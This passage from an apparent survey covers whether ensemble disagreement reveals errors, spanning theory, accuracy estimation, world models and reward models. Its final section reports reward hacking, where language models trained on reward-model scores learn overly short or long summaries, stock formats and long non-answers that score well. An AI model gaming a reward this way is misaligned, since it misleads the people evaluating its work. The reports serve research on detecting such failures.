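Random labels barely changed accuracy but greatly improved calibration. The improvement persisted on test images corrupted in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. D-BAT, also tested, was less accurate than the plain ensemble with every network. But the benefit of random labels shrank as the labelled set grew towards 40,000 images, and with plenty of data, random labels made calibration worse.

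Pitas and Arbel don't explain this reversal, but the assigned labels may explain it. Each of the ten members is given a different class for each unlabelled image, so training pushes their average prediction towards a probability of 10% for every class. This lower confidence would help networks that are overconfident after training on only 1,000 labelled images, and harm networks whose confidence is mostly justified.

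The unlabelled images came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when members are made to disagree only on unfamiliar inputs. Better calibration of the average prediction doesn't show that members disagree more where they are wrong. Pitas and Arbel didn't measure how well the spread of predictions ranks errors or detects unfamiliar images.

### Accuracy and warnings in 2026

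*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* tests its blurred-image method more cleanly, by comparing heads trained with and without the disagreement term on the same frozen networks. With three networks of five heads each, adding the term lowered accuracy on familiar satellite images from 98.4% to 98.3% for a transformer and left it at 98.5% for a ResNet. The AUROC of the heads' disagreement rose on all four unfamiliar collections, by 0.021 to 0.027 for the transformer and by 0.004 to 0.013 for the ResNet.

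A better ranking did not always improve detection at a fixed threshold. The paper also set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted the unfamiliar images that were accepted too. On the collection most like the training data, the ResNet heads accepted 39% of unfamiliar images with the disagreement term and 36% without it, although these rates varied by several points. Five full networks accepted 31%.

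In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) added diversity on the training images themselves without losing accuracy. They gave each head a small hidden layer and penalized correlations between the heads' hidden activations. The labels constrain only a head's output, so the heads can have different hidden activations and still classify the training images correctly.

On a frozen ResNet with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the AUROC of the heads' disagreement from 0.725 to 0.858 on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 and from 0.758 to 0.912 on very different ones. These scores were only about the same as those of the original network's confidence, 0.859 and 0.909. When Gillis and Spadon made the penalty eight times as strong, the heads became even more diverse, but the AUROCs fell to 0.765 and 0.833, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to as much as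 0.206.

The method did worse on a weaker network with about 81% accuracy. Compared with only penalizing similar weights, it made the spread on familiar images about 170 times as large and reduced the calibration error from 0.135 to 0.090. But it also lowered the AUROC of the disagreement from 0.644 to 0.591 on similar unfamiliar images and from 0.679 to 0.605 on very different ones. Gillis and Spadon attribute this to the network's poor features, which limit what the heads can distinguish however much they disagree.

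## What does the amount of disagreement measure in theory?

Accuracy, calibration and AUROC measure an ensemble's performance on a whole test set, but they don't give a meaning to the amount of disagreement on one new input. The usual interpretation is Bayesian and treats the members as rough samples from a posterior. Their disagreement then estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that both parts of this interpretation can fail.

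### A question that more of the same data can't settle

Young's main example has two regions of inputs. Every training input lies in region 0, where each label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, a hidden bit makes the labels either all 1 or all 0, with equal odds beforehand. The bit has no effect in region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

The training examples contain no information about the bit, however many there are, so uncertainty about the answer stays at ln 2 (0.693 nats). All of this uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, because anyone who knew the bit would know the answer. But many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Here more training data removes none of it, although a single labelled example from region 1 would remove it all.

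Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a kind that more data from the same source would reduce and a kind that only a different source can reduce. In the example of red threes and green eights, the uncertainty about whether colour or shape determines the label is of the second kind, and one labelled green three would remove it.

In a noisy version, each label in region 1 matches the bit 90% of the time. Noise then accounts for 0.325 of the 0.693 nats, and uncertainty about the bit accounts for the other 0.368. Ten labels from region 1 reduce the uncertainty about the bit to at most 0.006 nats. If one training input in 10,000 came from region 1, ordinary data collection would eventually reduce it too, but at least a quarter of it would remain after 7,800 examples.

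More data from the familiar region can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young shows this with two Gaussian processes that behave identically within the training range but vary by different amounts outside it. For a prediction outside the range, the uncertainty due to not knowing which process was right rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 nats with 32.

### When every member learns to hedge

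An ensemble that sampled the posterior faithfully would give the correct value of 0.368 in the noisy example. Half of its members would give label 1 a probability of 0.9 in region 1, and the other half would give it 0.1. Young proves that successful training can remove this disagreement.

The proof concerns predictors trained across many datasets, such as networks that take a whole dataset as input and make a prediction for a new point. The hidden bit varies between datasets, and nothing in the input reveals it. A member that always predicts 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20, while one that always predicts 0.5 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.69. All well-trained members therefore predict 0.5, and their disagreement is zero.

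In Young's experiment, eight small networks each took 12 coin flips from region 0 as input and predicted a label in region 1, with new datasets at every training step. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early figure was closer to the true value only by chance, because it came from the networks' random starting weights.

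The prediction of 0.5 is correct, so a calibration test would not detect a problem. But the ensemble no longer distinguishes an unknown bit from noise. Joint predictions would reveal this, as they did for the rabbit-or-duck drawing.

This result holds only if there is a single best predictor and training reaches it. An ordinary deep ensemble is trained on one dataset, in which the hidden bit does not vary, so nothing pushes its members towards predicting 0.5 in region 1.

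### When the starting weights set the spread

For ensembles trained on one dataset, Young analyses a linear model that has more weights than training examples, noise-free answers and no weight decay. Many different weight vectors fit such data perfectly. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and leaves the rest of each member's weights at their random starting values. If the starting weights have variance α², then

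variance of the members' predictions at x = α² ‖x_free‖²

where x_free is the part of x at right angles to every training input.

The linear model of the coloured digits is small enough to work through by hand. As before, c is the colour score and s is the shape score, and the data do not determine the difference between their weights.

| Image | (c, s) | ‖x_free‖² | Variance, α = 0.5 | Variance, α = 1 | Variance, α = 2 |
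|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red three | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three of no clear colour | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Green three | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

Doubling the starting scale α from 1 to 2 quadruples the variance on a green three from 2 to 8, although the training data and the quality of the fit stay the same.

If the true weights come from a normal prior with variance τ², the correct posterior variance is τ²‖x_free‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this value, so it can be far too large or far too small. Young confirmed the formula with 256 members, 60 weights and 20 examples. Across starting scales α from about 0.03 to 10, the median error was 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance matched the correct variance only where α equalled τ.

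In the linear model, the ensemble's variance and the correct variance share the factor ‖x_free‖², which depends only on the inputs. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for this model. Changing α rescales every row of the table without changing their order, so it wouldn't affect an AUROC, but it would affect which inputs exceed a fixed threshold and how wide the error bars are.

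The order is also less reliable than the table suggests, because it assumes that the prior has the same variance in every direction. If the prior variance were 1 in one free direction and 9 in another, inputs of equal length along the two directions would get the same disagreement, when one should get nine times as much as the other. Both problems appear in measurements on learned simulators. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports intervals that contained 15% of outcomes instead of 68%, and *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement ranked errors well only near familiar data.

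Very wide networks behave much like the linear model. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of an ensemble in the limit of infinite width. Each trained member is its random starting function plus a correction that makes it fit the data. The variance across members comes from the part of the starting functions that the correction doesn't cancel. This variance doesn't depend on the training answers.

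This variance generally differs from the variance of a Bayesian posterior because it depends on two different kernels. One describes how the members' functions vary before training, and the other describes how training at one input changes the output at another. According to Zanger and colleagues, He and colleagues (2020) made the two kernels match by adding a random function to each member. The ensemble's variance then exactly equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, but the prior of that process comes from the network's design, not from knowledge of the task.

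### What the four methods change

Anchoring replaces the accidental α² with the anchors' variance, so the spread is correct only if the prior is correct. If that variance is four times too large, the disagreement on a green three is also four times too large.

Randomized prior functions also let the user choose a scale, but the scale of the trainable part's initialization can still add to the variance. Suppose both parts of the linear model have random weights, with scale α for the trainable part's initial weights and β for the frozen part's weights. Without weight decay, training doesn't change either part's weights in the free directions, so the variance is (α² + β²)‖x_free‖². With α = 1 and β = 2, this gives 5‖x_free‖² instead of the intended 4‖x_free‖². Weight decay removes the α² term, as in the linear result of Osband and colleagues.

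Repulsive ensembles are designed to approximate the same kind of posterior, so they also depend on the prior. If they compare outputs only on training inputs, their disagreement elsewhere may still depend on the starting scale rather than the prior. In the linear model, these updates move the weights only in directions spanned by the training inputs, so the variance on a green three is still 2α².

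D-BAT and DivDis aren't designed to approximate a posterior. D-BAT maximizes disagreement within what the labels allow, which suits its worst-case bound but doesn't account for how probable each answer is. Suppose the hidden bit in Young's noise-free example is 1 with probability 0.99, so the correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.056 nats. If D-BAT's first member confidently predicts 1 in region 1, its second learns to predict 0 there, and their disagreement approaches 0.693 nats, just as it would if both values were equally likely. DivDis trains its members to give independent answers, a target that doesn't depend on those probabilities either.

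Such a pair of members can still show which inputs to label, but a disagreement of 0.693 between them doesn't mean that the two answers are equally likely.

### Redundant weights and extra width

A large network's weights can remain uncertain even after the function they compute is known. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer and more hidden units than the true function needs. Suppose the true function has one unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. For any q between 0 and 1, a larger network can replace that unit with two, one with both weights equal to √q and the other with both equal to √(1 − q). The two units contribute shares of q and 1 − q of the original unit's output.

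For a positive input x, the two units output qx + (1 − q)x = x, whatever q is. The sum of the squared weights is always 2, so weight decay doesn't favour any particular split. It does favour one of two networks that differ only in how they divide a product, such as 6 into 2 × 3 or 1 × 6.

Rügamer proves that with unlimited data, the posterior over such splits remains spread out while the variance of the predictions vanishes. In simulations with up to 16,384 examples, the shares closely followed the predicted distribution. The exact results cover only networks with one hidden layer and a normal prior. The results give another reason weight-space repulsion can separate members without making them disagree. Rügamer notes that working in function space largely avoids the problem.

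Disagreement can also measure how much predictions would change if the model were larger. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies ensembles in which each member has a fixed random hidden layer and learns only its output weights. If the hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, and training uses no weight decay, the average prediction of infinitely many members equals that of a single infinitely wide model. The members' variance is therefore the average squared difference between one member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's.

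This quantity is related to Bayesian uncertainty in one special case. If the values of the hidden units are normally distributed, the variance equals

r² ‖f‖² / (D − N − 1)

where r² is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process at the input, ‖f‖² measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model's function, D is the number of hidden units and N is the number of training examples. With 6 examples, going from 200 to 400 units changes the denominator from 193 to 393. The disagreement halves, although the data and the Gaussian process's uncertainty are the same.

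In that special case, disagreement still ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does. With more realistic hidden units, the ratio between the two variances can change from input to input. Dern and colleagues found large differences between the two variances for the common ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold, in an example with 6 data points and 200 units. The members' output weights start at zero here, so they have none of the starting noise in Young's formula, and all of their disagreement comes from the random hidden layers. Real networks also train their hidden layers, so these results apply to them only by analogy.

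### Errors that all members share

Even a correct measure of the variation between members leaves out the errors they have in common. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive an identity that makes this explicit:

expected risk = bias + disagreement + average entropy of the members

The risk is the average penalty when outcomes are drawn from the members' predictions and the loss uses the true probabilities. For the usual classification loss, disagreement is the mutual information, and bias is the divergence of the averaged prediction from the truth. If two members both give a label a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.1, the disagreement is zero and the bias is 1.76. Computing the disagreement requires only the predictions, but computing the bias also requires the true probabilities.

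*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates how much error the ensemble members share. It measures disagreement as the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction, which is the loss that ensembling removes. The remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and from error that disagreement can't reveal. One cause of this error is that every member is too small to represent the right function.

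Across several families of language models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 17% to 37% and shared error by about 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of the total error as models grew. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

Adding a diversity penalty increased the spread at every model size, but it also increased the members' losses, which largely cancelled the benefit. By this measure, the ensemble accounted for more of its members' error mainly because the members had become worse, and the extra disagreement didn't reveal existing uncertainty.

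Ravanbakhsh and colleagues disagree with Dern and colleagues about whether ensembles offer an advantage over one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' scaling laws predict that ensembles eventually outperform a larger model given the same resources, but most of the ensembles they tested had a higher loss than the larger model.

### Exact inference with an unhelpful prior

Many of these problems come from ensembles being poor samples from the posterior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that even the exact posterior need not do better. In the paper's simplest example, a learner considers only two functions, which differ on every input. Data from a small region are enough to identify the right one, so epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in the training data.

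Whether uncertainty rises away from the data depends on the prior over functions. For a Gaussian process, the posterior variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − Σᵢ bᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where k is the prior covariance, the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, and the weights bᵢ(x) depend on the data. If k falls with distance, as in the exponential formula that Diaz-Bone and colleagues approximate with cosine waves, the prior variance k(x, x) is the same everywhere. The sum is large near training inputs and small far from them, so uncertainty is high where data are missing.

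An infinitely wide ReLU network is also a Gaussian process, but its prior variance differs between inputs and its covariance doesn't behave like a distance measure. D'Angelo and Henning found that its exact posterior uncertainty followed the location of the data less well in two dimensions. Networks of ordinary width gave similar results under careful sampling. In a test on handwritten digits, the highest uncertainty for a familiar digit was much higher than the lowest uncertainty for a picture of clothing. These are extremes, so they show that the two groups overlap but not how often detection would fail.

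Better sampling can't solve this problem, because the exact posterior already has it. Changing the prior can solve it, at least in low dimensions, where replacing ReLU units with cosine units gave uncertainty that followed the data. Other methods impose a chosen function-space prior on any network architecture, but only at inputs the user specifies. The user has to guess which unfamiliar inputs will matter, much as D-BAT's users do when they choose an unlabelled set.

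### Can a stated prior be tested?

A Bayesian can argue that every ensemble has a prior, whether or not anyone chose it, and that a stated prior is better because people can criticize it, compare it with alternatives and improve it. People usually compare priors by their marginal likelihood, which is the probability a prior assigns to the observed data before any fitting.

D'Angelo and Henning compared a prior that favours periodic functions with the distance-based prior on data from a periodic curve. The periodic prior had the higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6) and about half the squared error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029). But its uncertainty stayed low far from the data, so high uncertainty no longer marked unfamiliar inputs. This confidence is justified if the curve is periodic everywhere, because an unfamiliar input can still have a predictable answer. If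 the pattern stops beyond the observed range, the predictions there will be confident and wrong, and data from within the range would not reveal the error.

Young's noise-free example strengthens this objection. One prior for the hidden bit might give even odds, while another gives the value 1 a probability of 0.99. Both assign a probability of 0.5ⁿ to any sequence of n labels from region 0, so their marginal likelihoods are equal for every possible training set, and no amount of training data can favour one over the other. Yet they imply epistemic uncertainties of 0.693 and 0.056 in region 1.

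The coloured digits allow a partial test. The training data determine the sum of the colour and shape weights, and a surprisingly large sum would be evidence for a larger prior variance. If the prior treats the two weights as independent with the same variance, that evidence also changes the predicted spread on green threes. This inference depends entirely on that assumption about the prior, because a prior can give the difference between the weights any variance without changing the probability of the training data.

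The reply is therefore right that a stated prior is easier to criticize than an accidental one, but the training data can't test the part of the prior that matters most away from that data. Testing that part requires other evidence, such as labels from the new region or earlier problems of the same kind. Young's eight networks used earlier problems. After many datasets in which the bit was 1 half the time, they had learned the correct even odds, though by then their disagreement had almost vanished.

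## Does disagreement pick out real errors in practice?

Familiar data can't show whether disagreement has the right size elsewhere, but anyone who has the right answers for some new inputs can compare disagreement with actual errors there. Such experiments test three different abilities:

1. noticing that an input is unfamiliar
2. estimating the average error rate on a new dataset
3. ranking single inputs by how wrong the prediction is

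A score can do well on the first two and fail the third. Suppose five ensemble members classify ten images. The disagreement on each image is the fraction of the ten pairs of members that give different answers.

| Images | Number | Members that are right | Disagreement | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 4 | 5 of 5 | 0 | Right |
| Familiar but misleading | 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 | Wrong |
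| Unfamiliar | 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.4 | Right |

Members disagree more on every unfamiliar image than on any familiar one, so disagreement detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 1. The average disagreement also equals the members' average error rate, 0.2. But the majority is right on all five images where members disagree, and its only error is one that every member makes. Disagreement therefore ranks the majority's errors with an AUROC of 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The detection scores for repulsive ensembles thus give little evidence of how well those ensembles would rank errors.

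### Average error from ordinary disagreement

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the rate at which two networks disagree on test images is usually close to their error rate. They trained ResNets on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied what differed between the two networks in a pair. In principle, two networks that each misclassify a third of the test images could disagree on none of them or on as many as two thirds, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

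| What differs within a pair | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training images | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Starting weights | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the training images | 0.335 | 0.302 |

This is ordinary disagreement, with no term in the loss to encourage it. The match is useful because measuring disagreement requires no labels.

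Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average, the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate if the ensemble is calibrated. For example, if 80% of networks from different random seeds would call each image in a group a three and the other 20% an eight, calibration means that 80% of these images really are threes and 20% are eights. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A random network is wrong with probability 0.2 on the threes and 0.8 on the eights, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

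Within this group, disagreement is the same for the eights and the threes, although the networks are wrong four times as often on the eights. Disagreement could still rank the whole group above one where the networks split 99 to 1. Jiang and colleagues note that, for real networks, disagreement is larger than error on a significant share of inputs and smaller on another. They also note that these differences cancel in the average, as they do in the invented example.

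They also tested whether disagreement matched error on PACS, a collection that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Networks pretrained on ImageNet learned from one style and classified the others. Disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

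Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular because it requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the new data, and checking that takes the labels the method was meant to replace. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both test sets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, even as the calibration that the theory relies on deteriorated.

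Disagreement picks out none of the errors on green threes if every member labels the coloured digits by colour. The members all give these images the same wrong label, so disagreement is zero while the error rate is 100%.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a weaker assumption. They don't need disagreement to equal error, only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between the familiar and the new data. The basic method has three steps:

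1. For a collection of networks, measure how often each pair agrees on familiar data and on new data.
2. Convert these rates with the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), and fit a straight line that predicts agreement on the new data from agreement on the familiar data.
3. Apply the same line to each network's accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

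The error in the estimate depends on how closely the agreement line follows the true accuracy line, which Baek and colleagues also fitted, using labels. For a network with 90% accuracy on familiar data, the agreement line gives an estimate of 86.5% on a collection of satellite images, and the accuracy line gives 85.5%. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives 80.2% and the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

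The next table shows the average absolute error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for a refined version of the method and for treating agreement as accuracy. R² measures how closely the agreement rates followed a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| New data | R² of the agreement line | Line method | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
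| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Tumour images from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

Baek and colleagues point out that users can check the fit without labels and distrust the estimate if the points don't form a line. That check would have caught the last two cases but not CIFAR-10.2, where the fit was nearly perfect but the slope was wrong. The matching slopes also seem to be specific to neural networks, since random forests and several other kinds of model didn't show them.

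Both methods depend on how ordinary networks happen to vary, so adding disagreement on purpose would make them fail. A D-BAT pair that gives opposite answers to every unlabelled image has a disagreement rate of 100%, whatever its error rate.

### Average error from induced disagreement

Other methods train networks to disagree and use the result to estimate the error of a separate classifier already in use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, do this in rounds:

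1. Train an ensemble on the labelled data.
2. Flag every new input on which the ensemble's majority answer differs from the classifier's.
3. Attach the majority answer to each flagged input as a provisional label.
4. Train another ensemble on the labelled data and the flagged inputs, with the flagged inputs counting a tenth as much.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then report the flagged inputs as errors and the unflagged share as the classifier's accuracy.

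The first round uses ordinary disagreement. In later rounds, the members learn to contradict the classifier by training on the provisional labels, so part of their disagreement comes from this training. Most experiments used five members and five rounds.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the ensembles meet three conditions. The members must rarely be wrong where the classifier is right, mostly disagree with it on the flagged inputs, and either be right or disagree with one another on its remaining errors. In a test on digits in an unfamiliar style, the members were wrong on at most 3.4% of the inputs the classifier got right and agreed with it on at most 0.7% of the flagged ones. On the errors they had neither flagged nor confidently corrected, two members disagreed at least 26.6% of the time.

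One version trains members from different random starts. The other uses snapshots from a single training run as members, and makes the network's internal features look alike on the labelled and new data. The table compares both versions with a classifier's own confidence. The estimation error is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. The F1 score measures error detection by combining the share of flagged inputs that are real errors with the share of real errors that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

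| New data | Measure | Classifier's confidence | Random starts | Matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Estimation error | 0.353 | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| | F1 | 0.505 | 0.654 | 0.872 |
| Wildlife cameras | Estimation error | 0.388 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| | F1 | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| Amazon reviews | Estimation error | 0.290 | 0.065 | 0.018 |
| | F1 | 0.420 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

On the Amazon reviews, the version with matched features estimated accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, but it was hardly better than plain confidence at identifying which reviews the classifier got wrong. False alarms and missed errors can cancel out in the accuracy estimate, as they do for ordinary disagreement.

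Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best version depends on the data. In the wildlife images, the mix of animals differs between training and test data, so matching the features can line up the wrong classes. Random starts give better accuracy estimates there, but they don't make the members more accurate on the new data.

Simplicity bias could prevent the random-start version from finding any errors. If the classifier and every member label digits by colour, the majority answer matches the classifier's on a green three. The first round flags nothing, so later rounds have no provisional labels to learn from, and the estimated accuracy is 100%.

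Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the classifier's error instead of a direct estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled new data. The difference between the two disagreement rates is the disagreement discrepancy, and the bound is

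error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + disagreement discrepancy + sampling allowance

The allowance covers chance variation in the samples. With n familiar and m new examples and a 1 − δ chance that the bound holds, it equals

√( (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm) )

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points, so the bound is 5 + 26 + 3.4 = 34.4%.

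D-BAT's similar bound becomes useless if its second member is too flexible. Rosenfeld and Garg keep their bound informative by restricting the critic to a linear classifier that receives only the features or outputs of the network under test. Their bound therefore assumes that the network's discrepancy with the true labels is no larger than its discrepancy with the critic.

In tests on a wide range of image datasets, the bound held in nearly every case, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few violations all involved one type of learned representation. Earlier estimation methods tended to overstate accuracy, and they overstated it more as true accuracy fell.

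The title includes "almost" because the proof depends on an assumption, which Rosenfeld and Garg note is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The proof therefore replaces one claim with another that seems plausible, and the main support for both is that they held in the experiments. Both would fail if a network's features recorded only colour. No linear critic could then tell a green three from a green eight, so it couldn't contradict the classifier on one without contradicting it on the other. The bound would be close to zero, while the error on green threes would be 100%.

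A valid bound also doesn't show which predictions are wrong, because the critic disagrees with the classifier wherever it can, including on inputs the classifier gets right.

### Ranking single predictions

The best recent measurements on single predictions concern ordinary disagreement. One set comes from world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action. For a simulated running robot, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* tested five predictors trained from different seeds on the same frozen image features. It reports rank correlations between disagreement and prediction error, where 1 means that both rank the predictions in the same order and 0 means no relation.

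The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the robot's actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) when they were random. A further test varied the starting situation and the later actions separately. The correlation weakened as either became less familiar, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

Disagreement tracked error better in two other families of world model, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 over a grid of starting situations and actions. Distance from the training data alone ranked errors much less well, with correlations of 0.521 and 0.140, so disagreement gave information about error beyond how unfamiliar the input was. Adding distance to disagreement with the same formula raised the correlation by 0.024 in the first family but lowered it by 0.020 and 0.028 in the other two.

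*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compared several methods on networks that predict air pressure and friction over the surface of a car. All the networks learned only from fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test cars included notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and estates, which differ more from fastbacks than notchbacks do. The study measured how well each uncertainty score detected the unfamiliar body styles and how well it ranked errors at different points on one car.

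| Method | Detecting notchbacks (AUROC) | Detecting estates (AUROC) | Ranking errors on estates (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.562 | 0.883 | 0.564 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 0.565 |
| Gaussian process on network features | 0.514 | 0.719 | 0.706 |

The ensemble was clearly the best at detecting estates, but the Gaussian process was better at locating errors on them. Part of that advantage came from an extra output that learned the typical size of the errors. Without it, the Gaussian process had a correlation of 0.614 and an AUROC of 0.684, so it was still better than the ensemble at locating errors and worse at detecting estates.

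The ensemble's spread was also too small. On fastbacks, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained only 68%. Multiplying the spread by constants fitted on other fastbacks raised that share to 95.4%. No constant can correct the mismatch between error and spread on estates, where the error in the pressure predictions was 35% higher than on fastbacks but the spread was only 11% higher.

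No method's uncertainty consistently tracked the error in the drag of the whole car. One reason is that a bias common to all the drag predictions adds an error that no uncertainty score can rank from case to case. Ensemble members can share such a bias and still disagree about many local details.

### Reward models

Shared errors do more harm when another system learns to exploit them. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that it gives higher scores to answers people would prefer. They then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model may learn to give it, a problem called reward hacking. Training the language model this way also makes its answers less like those people compared, so more and more of the reward model's inputs are off-distribution.

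In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether members that differ only by random seed would expose these errors. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. One task was assistant dialogue and the other two involved summaries.

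They first had to remove a purely arbitrary kind of disagreement. In the usual training method, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Only the difference between scores matters. One member could score two answers 2 and 1 while another scores them 102 and 101. They would agree completely about which answer is better and by how much, but the variance of their scores for each answer would be 2,500. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

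The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged on other data. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time on both the dialogue task and one of the summary tasks. Models with the same pretraining seed were more alike and tended to overrate the answers that the others ranked highest. Disagreement also grew as the language model trained, most of all when a weak penalty let the model drift far from its starting point.

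An ensemble can lower an answer's score when its members disagree, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the average. If three members score an answer 5, −1 and −1, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the final score is −1.8 and the answer is not rewarded for one member's mistake. If all three wrongly score the answer 3, the final score is still 3.

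In the experiments, ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed. But some reward hacking remained with all of them. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock formats. In one example, every ensemble member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

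The seeds therefore exposed errors that depended on the seed but missed those that all members shared. This is still ordinary disagreement, although it starts earlier in training than usual. All the members learned from the same human comparisons, which may be why they developed the same bias toward length or format. Another limit is that other models, not people, judged most of the results. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that its errors might be correlated with the ensemble's, so they used a separate language model as a second judge.

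Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) instead gives the members a common base model and trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each. To induce disagreement, it adds a diversity term, nuclear norm maximization, that pushes the adapters' weight matrices apart. But different weights need not produce different scores, as the results for weight-space repulsion showed. The adapters may also all inherit the same errors from the base model, as Eisenstein and colleagues found when members shared their pretraining.

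Finding out whether the diversity term exposes errors would require checking whether the added disagreement falls on answers that the reward model overrates. Less reward hacking wouldn't be enough evidence, because a penalty on uncertain answers can also help simply by keeping the language model close to familiar text, which the usual penalty on drift already does. The paper therefore treats the two penalties separately.

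More recent work has moved partly away from measuring spread. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models built from several specialized parts, reviews an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads on a shared network. It also reviews a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. A merged model has no spread, so if it is more reliable than its parts, the improvement comes from averaging and not from using disagreement as a warning.

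Where reward models disagree, a few human comparisons could show which members to trust, much as DivDis uses labels to choose between heads. But labelling only high-disagreement answers would miss a long, empty reply that every member scored highly.

### Separating added warnings from added mistakes

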